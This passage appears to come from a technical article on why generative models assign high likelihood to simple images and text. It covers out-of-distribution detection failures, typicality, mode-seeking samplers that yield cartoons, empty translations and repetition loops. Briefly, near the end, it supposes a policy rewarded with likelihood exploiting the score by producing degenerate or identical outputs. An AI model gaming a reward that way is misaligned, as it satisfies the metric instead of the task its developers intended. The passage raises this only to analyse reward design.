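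#### Where the bias appears inside a flow

The change-of-variables formula adds a latent term, for the density of the Gaussian noise, to a Jacobian term, for the stretching. When Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images, the ranking by total log-likelihood correlated at 0.9975 with the ranking by the Jacobian term, but at only 0.588 with the ranking by the latent term. They suggest that the latent term varies little because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, most Gaussian samples lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues had found a similar pattern when comparing datasets. Their latent term was slightly higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, but the Jacobian term was higher for SVHN by a larger margin.

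The bias doesn't depend on the Jacobian term. In constant-volume Glow, that term is identical for every image, yet SVHN still had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. This variant's coupling layers can shift pixel values but not scale them, so small prediction errors stay small, and a predictable image ends up near the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is highest.

Osada and colleagues measured this in five flow designs, including constant-volume Glow. They varied image complexity by averaging blocks of random noise, and by smoothing CIFAR-10 images or adding noise to them. In all ten combinations of design and image set, simpler images landed closer to the centre. The Jacobian term also rose as images became simpler in the three designs where it can vary. The bias can therefore enter through either term, so holding the Jacobian term constant does not rule it out.

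Osada and colleagues also link the two effects with a proposed inequality. Under this inequality, a very simple image must land in a dense region, or the network must be able to stretch the space around it strongly, or both. They base the inequality on their experiments and derive it analytically only by assuming that the images follow a simple Gaussian distribution, so it is better read as a summary of the pattern than as an independent cause.

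#### Making local prediction harder

If local prediction causes the bias, then obstructing it should weaken the bias. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a mask that makes information about part of an image pass through three layers before the network can use it to predict that part. They also tried a bottleneck that forces the network inside each coupling layer to pass its information through a small number of values. With either change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, reversing the usual order. Flows trained on celebrity faces also improved, but they still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

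They also replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a network trained to classify photographs. A flow trained on the features of one dataset then gave that dataset a higher average likelihood than the other two. The separation was nearly perfect for flows trained on faces or house numbers, but the flow trained on CIFAR-10 ranked a CIFAR-10 image above a house number in 73% of random pairs. These features keep information about what a picture shows and discard much of its texture, so the result supports the view that texture dominates the likelihood of raw pixels.

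Osada and colleagues point out that PixelCNN shows the same bias without coupling layers, so coupling layers are not a necessary part of the explanation. PixelCNN does predict pixels from their neighbours, however, so this objection does not rule out the more general claim about local prediction.

### High density with little probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can give house numbers a high density yet never generate one because even a very dense region contains almost no probability if its volume is tiny. The paper measures this volume with local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying within the set around which the model concentrates its probability. A circle drawn on a flat sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the sheet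 has two dimensions. Images of a single flat colour can vary in only three ways, the amounts of red, green and blue, while an image of gravel can vary in many more.

Their worked example is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussian clouds. The main cloud is shaped like a pancake, with width $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is shaped like a needle, with width $\sigma$ in only one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. If the needle has probability $\delta$, the ratio of the densities at the two centres is

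$$\frac{p(\text{centre of needle})}{p(\text{centre of pancake})}=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

If only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle and $\sigma$ is 10,000 times $\varepsilon$, the centre of the needle is still about ten times as dense as the centre of the pancake. Each further direction that the needle lacks would multiply this density ratio by 10,000, and images have thousands of directions.

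This also explains the asymmetry between datasets. If a model trained on simple images gave a high density to a large, varied set of complex ones, it would assign that set a lot of probability and so generate such images often, which doesn't happen.

Kamkari and colleagues report that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to handwritten digits. They cite this as evidence against the view that the models merely fit their training data badly, because a model's own samples follow its distribution exactly. The finding also shows that a model's typical output can have a much lower likelihood than a simpler image that the model would never produce.

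Kamkari and colleagues tested the explanation by estimating each image's intrinsic dimension and classing an image as unfamiliar if either its likelihood or its dimension was low. On the usual detection measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, likelihood alone scored 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Adding the dimension raised the score to 0.936. For a diffusion model, the score rose from 0.064 to 0.944. The gain was smaller when the unfamiliar images were faces, from 0.391 to 0.655 for the flow. Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension disagree widely on the actual values, but the researchers think their test works because it needs only how the values rank.

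The geometric and coding explanations are closely related. Every direction in which an image can vary takes bits to specify, so an image with few such directions has a short code. The geometric argument also explains how a model can assign high density to images it rarely generates. It doesn't explain why a network trained on animals and vehicles would assign high density to house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier work on local pixel correlations to explain that, and they describe their own account as complementary.

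### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that would remain even if a model had learned the true density exactly. The ranking of images by density depends on how the images are recorded. If an invertible function $f$ converts one way of recording an image into another, the change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

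$$p_{\text{new}}\big(f(x)\big)=\frac{p(x)}{\left|\det J_f(x)\right|}$$

One pixel is enough to show the effect. Suppose its brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so bright values are more common than dark ones. A file could store $x$, $x^2$ or $x^3$. All three hold the same information, because $x$ can be recovered from any of them.

| Stored value | Density at the stored value | Dark pixel ($x=0.2$) | Bright pixel ($x=0.8$) |
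|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| $x^2$ | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x^3$ | $2/(3x)$ | 3.33 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the bright pixel has four times the density of the dark one. Their densities are equal in the second row, and in the third the dark pixel has four times the density of the bright one. Cubing compresses the dark values into a narrower interval near zero, so the same probability is spread over less space and the density there rises.

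Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is an invertible way of recording the images that makes their density equal that score. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, say a standard Gaussian in two or more dimensions, for any two chosen points some recording swaps their densities. Ordinary steps such as camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling also change the values a model receives. A ratio of two densities for the same image avoids the problem, because both densities change by the same factor, which cancels.

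Kamkari and colleagues doubt that this explains the house-number result. They think it very plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In that case the true CIFAR-10 density is zero on every house number, and changing the coordinates cannot make it high. Le Lan and Dinh reply to this kind of objection that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. The disagreement is partly about whether to treat a dataset as an exact set of images or as images with slight noise.

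The argument in this form does not apply to token probabilities. Tokens are discrete, so there is no scale to stretch, and renumbering the vocabulary leaves the probability of every text unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh note that discrete data still involves arbitrary choices, such as how to split text into tokens and which near-identical inputs to count as the same. If an answer has a hundred equally likely wordings, each gets only 1% of the answer's total probability, while the only wording of another answer gets all of that answer's probability. A text's likelihood is that of its exact wording, so a formulaic answer can score higher than an equally probable one with many phrasings.

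Two image models that work with discrete values also favour simple images, so the bias cannot be just a by-product of continuous coordinates. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN that assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and one of Osada and colleagues' five flows uses integers throughout.

### Which explanations survive

The coding, local-prediction and geometric explanations are compatible because they address different questions. Unpredictable detail takes extra bits to encode under any model, networks learn to predict pixels in ways that also work on unfamiliar pictures, and the simple pictures that receive high likelihood occupy too little volume to turn up as samples. The coordinate argument is compatible with all three. It limits what a density ranking means but does not explain why plain images rank first on the ordinary pixel scale. The noise experiment refutes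 low variance as a general explanation. Constant-volume Glow and PixelCNN show that the bias requires neither a varying Jacobian term nor a coupling layer.

Two findings remain hard to explain. Lu and colleagues found that iGPT, trained on a single complex image, still ranked other images in almost the same order as it did after full training. This may be partly because even one photograph can teach a network that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but PixelCNN++ didn't keep its ranking when trained the same way. I-JEPA also favours simple images, though more weakly, and the coding explanation doesn't directly apply to it because its score isn't a code length. Lu and colleagues describe the underlying cause as an open problem.

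The coding explanation has the most direct consequence for anyone who wants to use likelihood as a reward. Even a perfect model would need more bits to encode an image of gravel than one of a painted wall, and so would give the gravel a lower likelihood. A developer therefore cannot remove the bias by training a better model and would have to change the score itself.

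## Why is the most likely output not a typical one?

Changing the score requires some idea of how likely a good output should be. The target could be the highest possible likelihood or the likelihood of the model's ordinary outputs, and these can differ greatly. In a distribution over long sequences or large images, the mode (the single output with the highest probability or density) is usually almost never sampled.

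### A biased coin

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the best guess for every toss. Each head has a surprisal of $-\log_2 0.9$, or 0.152 bits, so the whole sequence has 15.2 bits. A tail has 3.32 bits, so replacing one head with a tail makes a sequence nine times less probable. Any particular sequence with ten tails has 46.9 bits and is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads.

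Ten is still the most common number of tails, because about 17 trillion sequences of 100 tosses have ten tails and only one has none.

| Tails | Bits for each such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of this many tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 75 million | 3.4% |
| 10 | 46.9 | 17 trillion | 13.2% |
| 15 | 62.7 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% |
| 20 | 78.6 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

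Between 4 and 16 tails come up 97% of the time, giving the sequence an information content of 28 to 66 bits. MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, prints random strings of 100 symbols from a source with the same odds. Four of them have information contents of 50.1, 37.3, 65.9 and 56.4 bits, all far more than the 15.2 bits for all heads.

The average cost per toss is the entropy $H$ of the coin, here 0.469 bits. The typical set contains the sequences whose cost per toss is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

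$$H-\epsilon\;\le\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i)\;\le\;H+\epsilon$$

As the number of tosses grows, a sequence's surprisal (its negative log probability) varies less relative to its average. Over 10,000 tosses, the average is 4,690 bits with a standard deviation of only 95, while all heads has a surprisal of 1,520 bits, about 33 standard deviations below the average. Typical sequences together have nearly all of the probability, although each one is very unlikely.

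### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Continuous distributions behave the same way. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image comes independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every value is 0. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it is about 3,072, and the distance is about 55.4. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre. A sample could land near the centre only if all 3,072 values were close to 0.

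The distance depends on a balance between density and volume. The log-density falls by $r^2/2$ at distance $r$, while the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as $r^{3071}$. The probability of landing in the shell is their product, and its logarithm is

$$3071\,\log r-\frac{r^2}{2}+\text{constant}$$

This is largest where $r^2=3071$, again at a distance of 55.4. The log-density at the centre is about 1,536 nats higher than at an ordinary sample, but there is almost no volume around the centre.

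Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues illustrate this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples never look like it. They suspected that the house-number result had the same cause. Their earlier model of clothing pictures gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the model generate one.

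### When does the rule hold?

The coin example illustrates the asymptotic equipartition property. When a source makes many independent draws from one distribution, the average negative log-probability per draw is almost always close to the distribution's entropy. The sequences that occur therefore have roughly the same probability per draw.

The conditions matter for images because neighbouring pixels are not independent draws. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues say they know of comparable guarantees for only two other cases. One is log-concave densities, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. The other is stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from a single long enough run. Neither describes natural images in general.

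Suppose a model generates the wall and gravel patches from the previous section with equal probability. Including the one bit that specifies the kind, a wall patch takes about 97 bits and a gravel patch 385. The average is 241 bits, but no single patch is close to that, because one hidden choice affects every pixel in the patch and the pixels do not average out. The average over a batch of independently generated patches does get closer to 241 as the batch grows, with a standard deviation of about 102 bits for two patches and 29 bits for 25.

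A language model's tokens also depend on one another, and Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version that allows for this. They compare the cost of a text with the entropies of the model's own predictions along that same text. For a long text $y_1,\dots,y_N$ sampled from the model, the difference almost always becomes small:

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2 p_n(y_n)\;-\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n)\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

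Given the text so far, the next token's surprisal (its negative log probability) may be above or below the entropy of the prediction, but the difference is zero on average. Over a long text these differences mostly cancel, provided that no single token can have unlimited surprisal. The proof therefore assumes that every token the model can choose has a probability above some floor, such as one in ten billion.

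Mudireddy and colleagues tested the result on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger open model. The surprisal (negative log probability) of text each model generated stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. For Llama, the surprisal of an article from *Harper's Magazine* was several standard deviations higher than predicted. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations lower, or "over-typical", because the model had memorized them. Llama gave about 99% probability to each next token of the *Alice* excerpt, but randomly sampled text would still be expected to depart from the original after about 100 tokens.

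These results also show that typicality is different from quality. *Alice in Wonderland* is over-typical for Llama, but that doesn't make it a bad text. Some of the very long texts that Llama generated were ungrammatical and repetitive, yet their surprisal still matched the entropy of the model's predictions. This can happen because when a model falls into a loop and becomes nearly certain of every token, entropy and surprisal drop together.

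### A test that looks in both directions

The usual likelihood test flags an input only if its likelihood is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed also flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high, and designed their test for a batch of $M$ images from the same source.

The developer first estimates the model's entropy as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, $\hat H$. To set a threshold, the developer takes validation images that the model has not trained on and repeatedly draws batches of size $M$ from them, with replacement. This resampling is called bootstrapping. The gap between each batch's average and $\hat H$ shows how much familiar batches vary, and the threshold $\epsilon_M$ is the 99th percentile of these gaps. The test then flags a new batch $x_1,\dots,x_M$ if

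$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon_M$$

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST consists of pictures of letters. The test wrongly flagged between 0% and 5% of batches from the training source.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
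| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test flagged every ten-image batch of SVHN house numbers that Glow had assigned a higher likelihood than its own training data. Much of this success comes from checking whether a batch's average likelihood is too high as well as too low. A t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, did about as well on the same likelihoods. For example, with the model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 44% of two-image SVHN batches and all of the larger ones.

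A more literal test of the Gaussian argument worked less well. Glow turns images into Gaussian noise, so a developer can check whether the noise lies at the expected distance from the centre. With the CIFAR-10 model, this check flagged only 9% of SVHN batches of two and 35% of batches of 25. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the full likelihood may work better because it includes the stretching term, which the distance omits.

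#### Single images

A reward has to score one output at a time, so results for single images matter more here than results for batches. Wang and colleagues compared a one-sided test, which treats low likelihood as suspicious, with a two-sided test, which measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the median for familiar images. The first four rows below use PixelCNN++, and the last two use a related model, PixelSNAIL. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

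| Training data | Unfamiliar data | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The two-sided test fixes the worst failures but is still far from reliable. It also did worse than the one-sided test at telling celebrity faces from CIFAR-10 images. The faces tend to have a lower likelihood, so also rejecting high-likelihood images helps little and wrongly flags some plain CIFAR-10 images.

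#### Sources with the same likelihoods

Larger batches do not help when two sources have the same distribution of likelihoods. PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters almost exactly matched those for clothing, so the test stayed at 1% for every batch size. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces also gave similar likelihoods to faces and CIFAR-10 images. The average for CIFAR-10 was closer to $\hat H$ than the average for new faces, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the faces.

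In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that every test based on a single number has blind spots of this kind. One of their examples starts with points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and moves each to the diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The new points form a line instead of a round cloud, but their log-densities have the same distribution. Any test that uses only the log-density, whether one-sided or two-sided, is therefore no better than chance at telling the two sets of points apart.

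The images may still contain the missing information. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compared batches using the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each pixel. It flagged every ten-image batch of letters under the PixelCNN model, where the typicality test had failed.

### Typicality or an error in the model?

The typicality argument can explain the house-number result without assuming that the model is wrong, since even a perfect model of the coin gives all heads the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues think a modelling error is more plausible. They would not expect the true source of CIFAR-10 photographs to produce a house number even in infinitely many samples. If they are right, the correct density of a house number is zero, so the ordinary one-sided test would detect every house number if the model were perfect, and any high likelihood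 a model gives one is an error. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether the typical set is the right boundary. The typical set is small and has nearly all of the probability, but other sets do too. In the coin example, one could swap one sequence that has ten tails for all heads. The new set is the same size and has slightly more probability, but it includes all heads. Being small and probable therefore can't be the reason for treating all heads as foreign. The typical set is distinctive because its members have nearly equal probabilities, and they see no reason why detecting unfamiliar inputs should require that.

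They have to explain why such a serious mistake never shows up in the model's samples. In their example, there are one million real images, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign images that should have probability zero. If a model moves just 1% of the total probability to the foreign images, each of them becomes slightly more probable than each real image. The model's average negative log-likelihood on real images rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.8155. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% is enough, and only one sample in 10,000 would be foreign. Plain images may well be such a small group, because far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth picture than a textured one.

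On this view, the typicality test works because it compensates for a known error. If a model tends to give foreign images too much density, an unusually high likelihood suggests that an image is foreign, whatever its true density. Training can also prevent the error. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to give clothing a high likelihood and digits a low one, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with flows. This raised its one-sided detection score from 0.097 to 1.000, while its average log-likelihood for clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

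A detail of the typicality test supports this interpretation. Nalisnick and colleagues first estimated the entropy from the model's own samples, the natural choice for finding the model's typical set. With that estimate, the test missed every batch of letters under the Glow model trained on clothing, even in batches of 25. With an estimate from training images, it caught them all. An accurate model would give similar likelihoods to its samples and its training images, so the two estimates should have led to similar results.

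However, Wang and colleagues found that a simple Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 scored only 0.02 on SVHN house numbers with the one-sided test and 0.76 with the two-sided one, so the failure is not peculiar to deep networks. They also used a trained variational autoencoder as the true source and made outliers by setting half of its internal code to zero. As they expected, these outliers had a higher density under the true source than ordinary samples did. A correct model can therefore rate outliers highly. But the source can produce these outliers, and the experiment doesn't show that house numbers lie within the range of CIFAR-10.

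Kamkari and colleagues' later geometric account combines parts of both positions. They treat the high density of house numbers as an error, but they explain the absence of such samples by the tiny volume these images occupy, as the typicality argument does. This seems the most convincing reading of the house-number result, although it leaves unresolved the objection that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary.

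This disagreement matters less when a model is rewarded with its own likelihood. The reward uses the density the model assigns, and the output with the highest density can be far from the model's ordinary output whether or not that density is correct. The objection about house numbers is also weaker here. Plain and detailed pictures of a cat belong to the same distribution, because a plain picture is a legitimate, if unusual, response to a prompt for a cat.

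### Too much likelihood

If the reward is the likelihood itself, a more likely output always scores higher, so a coin-tossing policy would do best by always producing 100 heads. A two-sided score penalizes outputs that are either too likely or too unlikely. If it measures the distance from 46.9 bits, a sequence with ten tails scores best, and all heads, at 15.2 bits, scores exactly as badly as a sequence with 20 tails, at 78.6 bits. Once an output is as likely as the model's ordinary output, making it simpler or more predictable lowers its score.

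Some text generators apply the same idea to each token. In typical sampling, which Aboulalaâ describes, the model samples only from tokens whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy of its prediction. Suppose one token has a probability of 45% and 55 others have 1% each. The entropy is 4.2 bits, while the negative log-probability is 1.2 bits for the leading token and 6.6 bits for each of the others. The leading token is further from the entropy, so a strict enough limit on that distance excludes the most probable token and keeps the rest.

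A developer who used a two-sided score as a reward would need to take the target from a frozen model. A target based on the current policy's own entropy would fall as the policy became more predictable, and 100 heads would eventually count as typical. Even a fixed target does not guarantee variety, because a policy could earn the best score by producing the same sequence with ten tails every time.

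## What do the most likely images and texts look like?

The most probable sequence of biased coin tosses is easy to work out, but nobody can list every possible picture or paragraph to find the most probable one, so researchers have built search methods that push a model's output towards higher likelihood. These searches find blank, cartoon-like or blurred pictures in image models, and empty or repetitive text in language models.

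### Steering an image model towards high density

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, by Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, starts from a partly denoised picture $x_t$ at noise level $t$. Adding noise to many different clean pictures $x_0$ could have produced $x_t$, and a diffusion model defines a density over them, $p(x_0\mid x_t)$. An ordinary sampler draws a picture at random from this density, whereas the paper looks for the picture with the highest density.

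The noise comes off gradually, so the method tracks the mode at every noise level $s$ between $t$ and zero. If this mode $y_s$ changes smoothly, it follows the equation

$$\frac{dy_s}{ds}=f(s)\,y_s-g^2(s)\,\nabla\log p_s(y_s)-\tfrac12\,g^2(s)\,A^{-1}\,\nabla\Delta\log p_s(y_s)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ come from the noise schedule. The gradient $\nabla\log p_s$, called the score, is the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and the network estimates it. The last term corrects for how the density curves. It uses a matrix $A$ with one row and one column for every pixel value. Computing and inverting $A$ makes each step take at least 6,000 times as much computation as running the network once on a CIFAR-10 picture. For pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, the factor is about 400,000. The smooth path also may not exist. In a one-dimensional example with three Gaussian peaks, the mode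 jumps partway through.

The practical version drops the last term, which is zero when the data are Gaussian. It generates a picture as usual down to a chosen noise level, then follows the two remaining terms to the end without adding randomness. The score term, which moves the picture towards higher density, is twice as large as in the standard deterministic sampler. For real pictures, the new sampler does not find the exact mode, but it greatly raises the likelihood. The table gives averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

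| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

(The figures can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) A face picture has 196,608 values, so its gain of about 5 bits per value adds up to nearly a million bits. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg compared the high-density pictures with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy picture, and none of the completions had a higher density at any noise level they tried.

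### Cartoons from a model that never saw any

The high-density images varied with the noise level at which the sampler switched over. A high level gave blank images, a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and a low level gave blurred photographs. The training sets contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the same kinds of images even though every prompt began with "A photo of".

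The coding explanation suggests why the most likely images look like cartoons at moderate noise levels. At that stage, the half-finished picture already fixes the main shapes and colours but leaves the texture open. An ordinary sample has one of a vast number of possible textures, each with a low density. A smooth patch of colour has a higher density than any of them, so the densest completion fills in every region smoothly, which turns a photograph into a cartoon. At a high noise level the shapes are open too, so the densest completion is blank, while at a low level only the finest detail is left to smooth away. This can happen even if the training data contains no cartoons, just as 100 heads can be the most probable sequence for a biased coin that has never produced it.

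Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg also blurred real photographs of faces. The likelihood rose every time, and it rose more with more blur. The 97% correlation they found between likelihood and simplicity, measured by PNG size, comes from pooling 1,344 pictures at seven strengths of blur, including none. It is therefore mostly evidence about blurring, and only weak evidence of how the model ranks unaltered faces.

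Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) provide a better comparison in *Devil is in the Details*. For EDM2, a model of 512 × 512 ImageNet pictures, the correlation between low density and large PNG files peaked at 84% when they measured density partway through denoising. A recent estimate of intrinsic dimension reached only 29% on the same test. This counts somewhat against the first paper's use of intrinsic dimension to explain the cartoons, although the estimate may be inaccurate.

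Karczewski and colleagues point out that the network's predictions are accurate only for typical noisy pictures, and that the high-density sampler is designed to move away from these. Some of the million bits gained in likelihood may therefore be an error in the model's density.

### Choosing how much detail to generate

The follow-up paper gives users a way to control the density of a generated picture. An older trick is to shrink the initial noise before generating a picture, which removes detail but keeps the content. Shrinking the noise moves it towards the centre of its Gaussian, where the density is highest. Karczewski and colleagues derived a condition under which this also raises the density of the finished picture, and found that the condition held for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all of them in EDM2.

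Their own method, density guidance, instead aims for a chosen quantile $q$ of the log-density. At each step it multiplies the score by

$$\eta=1+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\;\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\lVert\sigma_t\nabla\log p_t(x)\rVert^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the picture, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ converts the quantile into standard deviations from the average. At the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is zero and the sampler is the ordinary one. Aiming for the 99th percentile takes surprisingly little. For a picture with 3,072 values, the denominator is also about 3,072 near the start of sampling, so $\eta$ is about 1.06. For the 1st percentile it is about 0.94.

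Within this range, higher density gives smoother pictures and lower density gives richer texture, and the paper's samples remain realistic in both directions. Outside it, very high densities produce sketches and blurs again, and very low densities produce broken images. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) had already run into the low-density problem in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. They steered a diffusion model towards unusual pictures, measuring density in a classifier's features because the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates did not match human judgement. Steering too hard produced poor pictures that still met the target, so they had to add a second signal to keep the output close to real photographs. Reversing the sign of a likelihood reward would therefore not make it a reward for quality.

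### Empty translations

An exact search for the mode is possible for text because adding a token never raises a text's probability. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this to find the most probable translation under an English–German model. They started with a translation from beam search, a common method that keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs and extends each by one token at a time. They then searched through all other translations, abandoning each partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete one so far.

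For 51.8% of the 2,169 test sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search scored higher only because it often missed the most probable output. It did so for 57.7% of sentences when it kept ten partial translations, and for 53.6% when it kept a hundred.

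An empty translation consists of a single token, the end-of-text marker, so its probability depends on only one prediction. Suppose the model gives that marker a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the start. A 20-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 1 in 27,000, so the empty one is 27 times as probable. The gap widens for longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for nearly all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

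With a larger, better model from the same group, the most probable translation was empty for only 25.8% of sentences. Ruling out very short translations did not help much, because the search then tended to return translations only a little longer than the minimum. But when Stahlberg and Byrne required the length of the human translation, the most probable translations were good. On the roughly half of the test set where exact search was feasible, it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

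### The repetition loop

In open-ended text, the problem is repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had a language model continue passages by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in the continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model's vocabulary was also narrower. When it predicted each next token of real text, its top choices included 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the text itself.

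Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, worked out how such loops form. They compared the probability a model gave to "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone, then repeated the sentence more times and measured again. Across 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, one earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised it almost steadily until it levelled off. This happened even with meaningless strings of randomly chosen tokens.

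The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the ones greedy decoding produces. Once such a sentence has appeared twice, a third copy is more probable than the second was, and the model repeats it indefinitely. One continuation of a passage about a lunar crater kept repeating a sentence that placed the crater "on the southern edge of the northern highlands". In human text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

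Text that repeats the same sentence over and over can have a high likelihood because, like an image of a blank wall, most of it is predictable from the rest. Suppose a model gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.2 the first time the sentence appears and 0.9 in each repeat. The first copy has a negative log-likelihood of 23 bits and each repeat adds 1.5 bits, so five copies total 29 bits, while five different sentences at 0.2 per token would total 116. Dividing the log-likelihood by length removes the advantage of an empty text but not that of a repetitive one, because the average number of bits per token keeps falling with each repeat.

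#### What causes the loops?

Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition to maximum likelihood training, which adjusts the whole distribution and puts little emphasis on which token is most likely. They added a penalty of $-\log(1-p(c))$ for each unwanted token $c$, such as one that continues a repeated phrase, and this substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. Xu and colleagues trained on artificial passages of repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught the model to lower a sentence's probability each time it repeats. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

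*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) attributes these loops to the training data. Human writing repeats names and phrases for good reasons, and a model may learn to repeat them too often. Li and colleagues sorted the text in each of five collections by how often it repeated pairs of words, split it into six parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Hiding repeated phrases from the model during training also reduced the loops.

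They argue that the other remedies work because they too penalize repetition in training. Even if that is right, the training objective could still be a cause. Ordinary text repeats whole sentences so rarely that a model with no tendency to overgeneralize would not learn to loop from it. Models learn copying from the data, and something in how they learn extends it far beyond what the data contain.

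### The likelihood trap

Empty texts and loops are extreme cases, so they don't show whether moderately high likelihood is good or bad. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 text continuations with widely different likelihoods, all from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. The researchers named this the likelihood trap.

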